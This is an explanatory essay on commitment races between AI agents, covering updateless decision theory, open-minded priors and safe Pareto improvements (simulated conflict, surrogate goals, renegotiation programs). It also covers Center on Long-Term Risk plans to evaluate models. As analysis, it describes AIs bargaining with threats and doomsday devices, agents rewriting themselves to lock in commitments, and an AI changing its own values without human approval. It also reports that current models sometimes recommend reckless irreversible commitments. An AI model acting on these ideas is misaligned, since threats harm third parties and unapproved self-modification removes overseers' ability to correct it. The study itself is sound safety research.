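Kokotajlo, who named the commitment races problem, doubted that open-minded updatelessness solved it. In the comments on *Open-minded updatelessness*, he argued that agents would race to adopt strange strategies so that others, on discovering them, would rebuild their priors and give in. In his example, a bully threatens an open-minded victim despite knowing that it won't update on the threat. The bully does this because the threat will make the victim aware of a possibility it hadn't considered, and the victim will then give in.

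The proposal's defenders replied that Alice ends up doing what she would have wanted to do if she had known about crazy predictors all along. An adversary can therefore influence her this way only by making her aware of something she would have wanted to know before she committed. They also argued that open-mindedness removes a reason to stop thinking. An open-minded agent can keep looking for possibilities it has missed, because it wants to act on its better-informed prior.

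Kokotajlo asked how this was any less objectionable than ordinary exploitation, since a person who gives in to threats would also have wanted to give in if they had known from the beginning that a threat was coming. The defenders answered that they meant an agent that knows it *might* meet a crazy opponent, not one certain that it will.

That answer limits what a bully can achieve. Alice gives in only if her rebuilt prior makes crazy predictors common enough, and seeing one predictor dare is not supposed to change how common she thinks they are. If she had already considered them and put them at 5 per cent, she would learn nothing new from the dare and would hold firm. Kokotajlo found it plausible that a rebuilt prior would be harder to influence than ordinary beliefs, and that open-minded agents would do better than naive consequentialists. But he did not expect this to solve the whole problem,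 and he wanted someone to work out how much of it this would solve.

Alice's even split is a bad rule for weighing possibilities that other people suggest to her. If every newly imagined type of opponent gets an equal share of her prior, a bully can win concessions by inventing a new type. Macé and colleagues call the even split unrealistic and use it only as an illustration. They suggest that Alice might instead consider what evolutionary processes could have produced her opponents, and how often those processes would produce one that always dares.

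### Leaving room for the unknown

Another reader of the proposal thought Alice needed no special method for revising commitments. If she knows that her model may be incomplete, she can allow for this in her probabilities from the start and then decide whether to commit based on the expected payoff. Against a normal opponent, being able to take back a commitment would only hurt her.

She could allow for it with a catch-all hypothesis, which covers the case that all the specific possibilities she has thought of are wrong. The defenders agreed that she should have one and that it might stop her from making a bad commitment. But once she thought of the crazy predictor, she would still have to decide whether to keep judging her commitment by her old prior or switch to the one she now thinks she should have had.

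A catch-all is also hard to use, because she has to guess how her policies would do in situations she cannot describe, with very little to base the guess on. Suppose she gives the catch-all a probability of 20 per cent and assumes that a policy of swerving would give her a payoff of −1 whatever happens. If she guesses that daring would cause a crash in a third of the catch-all cases, daring has an expected payoff of about −0.67, and she commits to it. If she guesses two thirds, the expected payoff is about −1.33, and she doesn't.

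Philosophers disagree about whether catch-alls are legitimate. Chloé de Canson, in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, defends them and argues that standard Bayesianism can accommodate awareness growth as a refinement of what an agent already believes. If that is right, Alice could take the crazy predictor's probability out of her catch-all, so it could be no more than the 20 per cent she had set aside. An opponent would then be less able to frighten her with new possibilities.

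### Why an updateless agent might never learn

Abram Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) starts from a different problem. It argues that updateless decision theory (UDT) can prevent an agent from learning what world it lives in.

Demski imagines a counterfactual mugging that repeats every week based on a single coin toss. You lost the toss, so the mugger asks you for $100 every week, forever. If you had won, it would have paid you $10,000 for each week in which you would have paid after losing. Before the toss, the expected value of paying is ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950 a week, so an updateless agent never stops paying. By the hundredth week, it has paid $10,000 because of a coin toss almost two years earlier. He expected many people who would pay once to start feeling foolish, especially if the mugger used a digit of pi instead of a coin. Some of his readers said they would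 happily keep paying.

His other example, Lizard World, doesn't depend on that intuition. Suppose your prior gives you a 50 per cent chance of finding yourself on Earth and a 50 per cent chance of finding yourself in a world of lizards who reward people whose policy is to update. If their reward is worth more than the $450 expected from paying in an ordinary counterfactual mugging, an updateless agent refuses to pay on Earth. It still refuses after decades without seeing a lizard, because it judges its policy from a prior in which the lizards were as likely as Earth.

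An updateful agent in the same position would eventually stop caring about the lizards. An agent needs a broad prior to learn about many different worlds, but such a prior also includes a lot of strange ones, and these may govern an updateless agent's behaviour forever. One reader suggested that for every world that rewards updating there might be another that punishes it. Demski accepted that he had overstated the danger, but he didn't expect all the strange worlds to cancel out.

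Demski considered letting the agent's prior lag behind the evidence, so that the agent eventually accepts every fact. An agent whose prior lagged by a year would pay the weekly mugger about 52 times, or $5,200, and then stop. It would still pay a mugger who tossed a new coin each time, so it would keep some of the benefits of updatelessness. Demski offered this rule to show what UDT lacks, and did not claim it was the right one.

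He also suggested treating the possible worlds as parties to a bargain. Suppose you have $500 and the mugger will come five times. If the winning and losing versions of you split the gains by maximising the product of their final wealth, as in the Nash solution, you should pay twice. That leaves the losing version with $300 and the winning version with $20,500, and paying a third time would lower the product from 6.15 million to 6.10 million. Demski called the idea hand-wavy, but it shows how an agent could make limited sacrifices for a world that didn't happen.

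Demski's main argument is about which prior to use. Suppose we know exactly what humans value and can build an updateless AI to pursue it, but still have to give it a prior. We might want it to use the human prior, but we don't know exactly what that is. Suppose we have narrowed it down to two candidates, and the AI could find out which is correct. If one candidate is bad enough, an AI that forever gave each of them half the weight could cause a catastrophe, so we would want it to learn which is correct and use that one. Demski thinks we are in the same position, because we are still working out which prior we endorse, and that we should revise ours as we learn more.

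Clifton later said that the original proposal was meant to allow revision through "philosophy", by which he meant reflection on how to set priors, as well as in response to a possibility nobody had thought of.

### Would an agent stay open-minded?

An agent that expects to revise its prior may want to prevent the revision. Before the first toss, the agent with the one-year lag values every payment at $4,950, including those it will later refuse to make, so it would like to rewrite itself so that it never revises its prior. Demski raised this objection himself, through an imaginary critic who says that any departure from updatelessness creates an incentive to become more updateless.

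Demski replied that he knew of no proof that updateless agents wouldn't also rewrite themselves. An agent with a broad prior might do so because of some nonsense in that prior. Staying updateless is the best plan only if the prior is trustworthy, and Demski thought that a prior formed before an agent had learned anything often would not be.

Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, then proved several results about when updateless agents preserve their own decision procedure. The simplest applies to fair situations, where what happens to an agent depends on what it does and not on how it decides. In these situations, an agent that chooses its entire policy at once never strictly prefers to modify itself. Any policy that involves self-modification produces the same outward behaviour as some policy that doesn't, so the two are equally good. They found this result unsatisfying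 because an agent that plans everything in advance never has to trust its later self.

Real agents have to make some decisions as they go, and this can make them fail to coordinate with themselves. In one example, an agent chooses between a red and a green button twice, and forgets its first choice before making the second. It gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and otherwise nothing. If it believes that it probably pressed red the first time, it will press red again. Demski and colleagues showed that agents that decide as they go also have no reason to modify themselves, assuming that such failures don't occur.

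In their most realistic theorem, the agent doesn't have to know what it will do later, but it does have to know how good its later choices will be. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. The theorem also lets each self-modification change only one of the agent's responses. They describe their results as sketches, and the theorems are about agents with a fixed prior, so the results don't establish that an open-minded agent would stay open-minded.

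Macé and colleagues had left that question to future work. They thought that an open-minded agent would want to become closed-minded only if at least one of three things were true:

- Staying open-minded takes more computation.
- The agent thinks that it might come to hold beliefs or preferences it doesn't endorse now.
- Others treat closed-minded agents differently, perhaps because a fixed policy is easier to simulate and therefore makes a more effective commitment.

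The last of these breaks the fairness assumption, since others are then responding to how the agent decides. This could easily happen in a commitment race, where agents try to read each other's reasoning. An open-minded agent would then have a reason to rule out further revisions to its commitments before its opponents did the same, so it would again be racing to commit first.

### Where the rebuilt prior comes from

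The proposal specifies when to rebuild a prior, but not what the new one should be. Some philosophers favour *reverse Bayesianism*, which keeps the probabilities of the old possibilities in the same ratio. An agent that gave X 70 per cent and Y 30 per cent could give a new possibility, Z, 10 per cent and reduce X to 63 and Y to 27. But the rule doesn't determine how much Z should get, so it doesn't help Alice, who had thought of only one type of predictor and needs to know whether the new type deserves more than 10 per cent. Critics also object that thinking of Z may itself be a reason to change how likely X is relative to Y.

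*How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows* (2022) takes the main arguments for the usual way of responding to evidence and applies them to awareness growth. The arguments all support the same rule for evidence, but they support several rules for awareness growth, some of which seem too weak and others too strong.

The problem is worse for logical uncertainty, such as not knowing a distant digit of pi until you compute it. To remain updateless about its own reasoning, an agent would need a prior from before it had done much thinking. Demski and colleagues call such a prior "terrible". In logical induction, a leading mathematical model of this kind of uncertainty, an agent's early beliefs can be almost anything.

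They want an agent with a bad early prior to act as if it had learned better whenever that benefits it. They illustrate this with a mugger who asks for $10 if the agent loses a coin toss and offers $100 if it wins. The coin's bias is unknown, but the agent first sees it tossed several times. If the mugger considers only what the agent would do after seeing those particular tosses, the agent should learn from them and pay as long as its chance of losing is below 10/11. If the mugger considers what the agent would do after every sequence it might have seen, the agent should ignore the tosses and always pay. An updateless agent can therefore learn from a fact as long as doing so doesn't affect how it fares in other possible worlds.

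Demski and colleagues don't yet know how to get the same behaviour from an agent that learns by thinking, partly because it is unclear what should count as an observation while it thinks. According to his profile at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, Demski has since given these questions lower priority. He now studies when one updateful reasoner should trust another, where one represents human scientific and philosophical progress and the other represents progress in AI.

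## When commitments clash, and how the damage could be limited

Open-minded updatelessness lets an agent correct a commitment it made without relevant knowledge, such as what the other side considers fair. DiGiovanni accepted this in 2023 but thought it did not solve the more basic problem. Updateless agents deliberately ignore each other's demands, so two of them are like drivers in a game of Chicken who choose at the same moment, however long they have thought beforehand.

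The payoffs below are illustrative, and each is the payoff to the driver making the choice.

| | Other driver swerves | Other driver dares |
|---|---|---|
| **Swerve** | −0.5 | −1 |
| **Dare** | 0 | −10 |

Let *q* be the probability that the other driver swerves. Daring has an expected payoff of −10(1 − *q*) and swerving has one of −0.5*q* − (1 − *q*), so daring is better when *q* is above about 94.7 per cent. If both drivers put *q* at 96 per cent, each expects −0.4 from daring and −0.52 from swerving, so both dare and both get −10.

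Both drivers had considered an opponent who dares and given that possibility a probability of 4 per cent, so neither encounters a new idea that would lead an open-minded agent to revise its prior. If one of them had put *q* at 90 per cent, that driver would have swerved and nobody would have crashed, but nothing guarantees that two separately built AIs will start with compatible priors.

The threshold depends on how bad an agent considers a crash. An agent that valued a crash at −3 would dare whenever it thought the other was more than 80 per cent likely to swerve.

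### Keeping the demands and making the fight cheaper

The Center on Long-Term Risk published a research agenda in April 2026 that describes a similar clash between two AIs. Each can lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of a contested resource, but needs time to verify what the other has locked in, so both may lock in their demands before either has seen the other's. One fix is for each AI to demand 60 per cent unless it finds that the other has made an incompatible commitment. But an AI known to make this exception encourages the other to demand more, so each has a reason to leave it out.

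Another approach is to use safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how agents bargain that leave all of them better off whatever their original strategies were. The best-known examples don't alter anyone's demands. In simulated conflict, for example, the agents bargain as they would have anyway, but if they fail to agree, they accept the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one.

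Suppose the resource consists of 100 units, a war would destroy 40 of them, and each AI has an even chance of winning the rest. If both demand 60 and go to war, each can expect 30. If they instead simulate the war and let the winner take the whole resource undamaged, each can expect 50. If one AI had a 70 per cent chance of winning, simulating the war would raise their expected shares from 42 and 18 to 70 and 30. They can do this without agreeing on a fair division, which they have already failed to do, but they need a simulation that both trust. That may be hard to get if either can exaggerate its strength and the other can't check.

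A surrogate goal diverts threats away from what an AI cares about. An AI that expects threats gives its successor an extra goal that doesn't matter to the AI itself, such as preventing anyone from building a certain useless statue. Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, and Tobias Baumann named it in a 2017 blog post.

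Suppose a second AI demands 60 units and threatens to destroy some of the first AI's property if it is refused. The attacker would lose 5 units by carrying out that threat, but only 4 by building the statue. If the successor is just as likely to give in to either threat, the attacker does better to threaten to build the statue. If the successor refuses and the attacker carries out its threat, the result is an unwanted statue, and the property survives. The attacker has no reason to change its demand much, and the successor gives in as often as before. This works only if the successor really cares about the statue. If the attacker suspects the successor will ignore the threat, it will go back to threatening the property.

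### Why an agent might refuse to take part

Making fights less damaging can encourage larger demands. In the example with 100 units, suppose an AI thinks the other will demand either 40 or 50. Demanding 50 gets it 50 either way. Demanding 60 gets it 60 if the other asks for 40, but leads to a fight if the other asks for 50. If a fight is worth 30 to the AI, demanding 60 has the higher expected value only if the AI thinks the other is more than two thirds likely to ask for 40. If a simulated fight is worth 50, demanding 60 has the higher expected value at any probability above zero. An AI that expects its opponent to reason this way may prefer to keep fights damaging.

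Yudkowsky's proposal for descending offers has the same difficulty. Each side first offers the outcome it considers fair. If the other side refuses, it makes new offers that are worse for itself and slightly worse for the other. For example, after offering 100 each, it might offer 98 for itself and 99 for the other, then 96 and 98. Two sides whose ideas of fairness are not too far apart should eventually agree. They lose some value but avoid a fight, and neither can gain by starting from a more selfish idea of fairness if the other's offers stay the same.

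DiGiovanni objected that an agent might refuse to use this procedure. He imagined a misaligned AI, Clippy, that doesn't much mind conflict and is confident that a friendly AI will back down to avoid it. If Clippy agrees to the procedure, the friendly AI no longer has to fear the worst outcome and may demand more, so Clippy refuses. The friendly AI could promise not to raise its demand, but to trust that promise, Clippy would have to verify what the friendly AI would have demanded had they not used the procedure.

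Clippy would need to verify a property that the Center on Long-Term Risk calls *participation independence*. An agent has this property if it makes the same demands as it would have made if the other side had refused to take part, so taking part doesn't weaken the other side's bargaining position. Some researchers also want *foreknowledge independence*, which requires an agent to make the demands it would have made if it had known in advance that the other side would refuse.

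An AI might demand 60 per cent from everyone because it expects most fights to be simulated. If it had known that a particular opponent would insist on a real fight, it would have demanded only 50 per cent. This AI has participation independence but lacks foreknowledge independence. If its opponents refuse to simulate the fight, the prospect of a safe Pareto improvement will have made a real war more likely.

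Foreknowledge independence may also require agents to adopt surrogate goals before they make any other bargaining commitments. An AI that already cares about the statue has a reason to moderate its demands, because large demands provoke threats against the statue. That reason is missing for an AI that sets its demands first, knowing that only its successor will care about the statue. Agents in a commitment race might therefore have to adopt surrogate goals very early, when they are already in a hurry.

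Agents might also refuse safe Pareto improvements in order to look aggressive. A 2026 post summarized in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* lists this as an obstacle, along with the incentive to make higher demands and the difficulty of choosing among several such improvements.

### When it pays to take part

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) proved that each agent will want to take part under certain conditions. In the paper's model, two players submit computer programs that can read each other's code. Each player chooses the program that looks best given its possibly mistaken beliefs about the other's program.

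Programs can clash even when they can read each other's code. In one example, two AI assistants are arranging a meeting for their principals. The first slot is worth 3 to one principal and 1 to the other, the second is worth 1 and 3 respectively, the third is worth 1 to each, and not meeting is worth 0 to both. Each player thinks the other's program will probably insist on its favourite slot but give way to a program that never compromises. Each therefore submits a program that never compromises, and the meeting doesn't take place.

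A *renegotiation program* first computes what would happen if both players used their original programs. If that outcome is wasteful and both renegotiation programs propose the same improvement, they adopt it. Otherwise, each acts as the original program would have. With such programs, the two assistants could both propose the third slot and get 1 each.

The 2026 agenda gives a higher-stakes example in which two agents, A and B, negotiate over the values of a successor AI. A demands half the influence. B demands 80 per cent and will set off a doomsday device if A refuses. With renegotiation programs, they still make these demands, but when the demands clash, both propose that each should try to take over without using any doomsday devices.

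Adding renegotiation to a player's program changes what it does only when both sides agree on an improvement, so the player can lose by adding it only if others treat the player worse for doing so. DiGiovanni and colleagues showed that players who are certain nobody will punish them for this always expect to do at least as well with renegotiation as without it.

The players could still clash over which improvement to propose, since they have to propose the same one. To reduce this risk, the researchers let each program announce a set of acceptable outcomes, which can depend on the other program, and then choose from the overlap. They proved that, under similar assumptions, each player will be willing to concede at least as far as the lowest payoff it could get in any efficient outcome. An outcome is efficient if nobody can do better without someone else doing worse.

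In the game of Chicken at the start of this section, that payoff is −1, which a driver gets for swerving while the other dares. Two drivers who would have crashed and got −10 each can therefore get −1 each. Against an opponent who dares, daring now gives a driver the same payoff as swerving, instead of a lower one. Drivers might therefore dare more often, unless they would lose the fallback by doing so.

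The guaranteed minimum can be very low. If two AIs are dividing 100 units, giving everything to either of them is efficient, so each AI's minimum is zero. The guarantee would protect them from a war that left both worse off than having nothing, but it would not improve on a war from which each expected 30.

The proof also assumes that the players commit simultaneously, know each other's payoffs and can read each other's code exactly. Agents in a race may instead commit one after the other. The Center has found in unpublished work that the main argument doesn't seem to need simultaneous commitment, but it still has to check this carefully.

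The assumption about punishment is also open to question. The argument for it is that an agent can offer its fallback only to opponents who don't bargain harder against agents that take part, so those who do would lose it. But an opponent may avoid looking at the details of another agent's program for fear that the details will influence its own decisions. It might check only whether the agent uses safe Pareto improvements, and demand more if it does. The algorithm in the proof also offers a fallback too freely, so an opponent has little to lose by renegotiating more aggressively. The Center thinks a conditional offer would fix this but hasn't yet confirmed it.

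### Promises that outsiders can check

Two governments, or two companies, can't usually read each other's source code. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) therefore studies promises that an observer can check afterwards, so that courts or the risk to a player's reputation could enforce them. In one method, called a *token game*, the players first agree what they will do in the real game after each combination of token moves. They then write down their token moves in secret and reveal them together.

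In their example, two countries dispute a sea passage opened by melting ice. Each can claim either the disputed part or the whole passage, and can back its claim with a diplomatic announcement or its navy. A country that claims the whole passage when the other doesn't will provoke international outrage and do badly. So without an agreement, both claim only the disputed part, and the choice between an announcement and the navy becomes a game of Chicken.

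| Moves | Original payoffs | Payoffs with the token game |
|---|---|---|
| Both announce | 2, 2 | 3.2, 3.2 |
| Only country 1 sends its navy | 5, 0 | 5, 2 |
| Only country 2 sends its navy | 0, 5 | 2, 5 |
| Both send their navies | −10, −10 | −4, −4 |

The improvement comes from options the countries would not otherwise use. If both claim the whole passage and only one sends its navy, that country gets 8 and the other gets −1. A lottery that gives country 1 the better position two times in three is worth 5 to country 1 and 2 to country 2, which improves on 5 and 0. If both write down "navy", they toss a fair coin to decide between sharing control and going to war, so they still fight half the time. (The paper prints −5.5 for this last case, but its own formula, which turns each payoff *v* into 0.6*v* + 2, gives −4.)

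The formula preserves the strategic structure of the original game, so Sauerberg and Oesterheld assume the countries would play both games the same way. If they do, each result leaves at least one country better off and neither worse off. The countries don't need to agree on who would have won.

Many games have no unused options of this kind. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) also allows players to pay each other. In one version of Chicken, driver 1 gets 6 and driver 2 gets 1 if only driver 1 dares. If only driver 2 dares, driver 1 gets 1 and driver 2 gets 5. They can agree that if driver 2 wins the token game, driver 1 will dare in the real game and pay driver 2 four units. Driver 1 then gets 2 instead of 1, while driver 2 still gets 5.

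Payments alone don't help if every outcome except a crash has the same total payoff. For a game in which that total is 6 and a crash gives each driver −9, Sauerberg and Oesterheld suggest bringing in an outsider. The drivers agree never to crash, but promise to pay the outsider 24 units if both choose "dare" in the token game. That would leave them with −9 each, the same as a crash, so they have as much reason to be careful as before. They sell the outsider this promise in advance and keep the money whatever happens. An outsider who thought each driver would dare one time in six would value the promise at 24 × 1/36, or about 0.67 units.

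In tests on 50,000 random two-player games of each size from three to nine actions per player, token games with payments produced safe Pareto improvements substantially more often than earlier methods did, and the improvements were larger. But payments tended to make it harder for players to agree on which improvement to use, since they could argue over how to share the gains. The method also assumes that players can pay any amount without loss. That might be reasonable in some commercial disputes, but an AI fighting for its survival may have no way to make a payment equivalent to losing a war.

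### Keeping the remedies available

The Center expects advanced AIs will probably use safe Pareto improvements without special help. Its April 2026 agenda is about the risk that earlier AIs, or the people in charge of them, will rule out these improvements by mistake. For example, developers might forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war then killed everyone who could approve a change, the AI could not adopt a surrogate goal. The Center suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI cannot reach any humans. It considers the added risk minimal, although an AI could misjudge whether the exception applied.

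The Center also plans to test whether current models endorse irreversible commitments without considering safer alternatives, and whether they suggest a safe Pareto improvement when one would clearly help. It also plans to test for mistakes in reasoning about other parties' incentives, and for overconfidence about questions that experts still dispute. It intends to start with conversations, then have AI agents negotiate through subagents, and later use more realistic simulated environments. It will also check whether models do better when given an explanation of safe Pareto improvements.

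Staff at the Center on Long-Term Risk announced in *Summer Update 2026* (2026) that they had posted a brief report on their first tests of whether models would make commitments that unwisely rule out these remedies. The update gives no results and says that a staff shortage is holding the work back. In *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning*, DiGiovanni (2026) describes how he plans to build on his attempts so far and gives rough criteria for an unambiguous failure. The April agenda does note informally that current models were mostly poor at reasoning about safe Pareto improvements, even with a lot of background material.

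One reader of the agenda asked why powerful AIs wouldn't work all this out for themselves, and what tests of current models could reveal about them. DiGiovanni replied that AI safety researchers often study current systems to prepare for more dangerous ones, and that early mistakes might be irreversible. According to the agenda, clear failures may appear in only a small fraction of high-stakes bargaining prompts, and how well the evidence will carry over to future AIs is an open question.

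A failed test can show that a model can recommend a reckless commitment, and repeating the test with a short explanation added can show whether the explanation prevents this. Neither result shows how often a later model, with different training and real resources at stake, would do the same. A model may also pass only because it recognised a textbook problem. The results would be most directly useful if companies or governments let models similar to the ones tested draft the instructions that bind their successors, because a mistake at that stage could persist even if the successors had better judgement.
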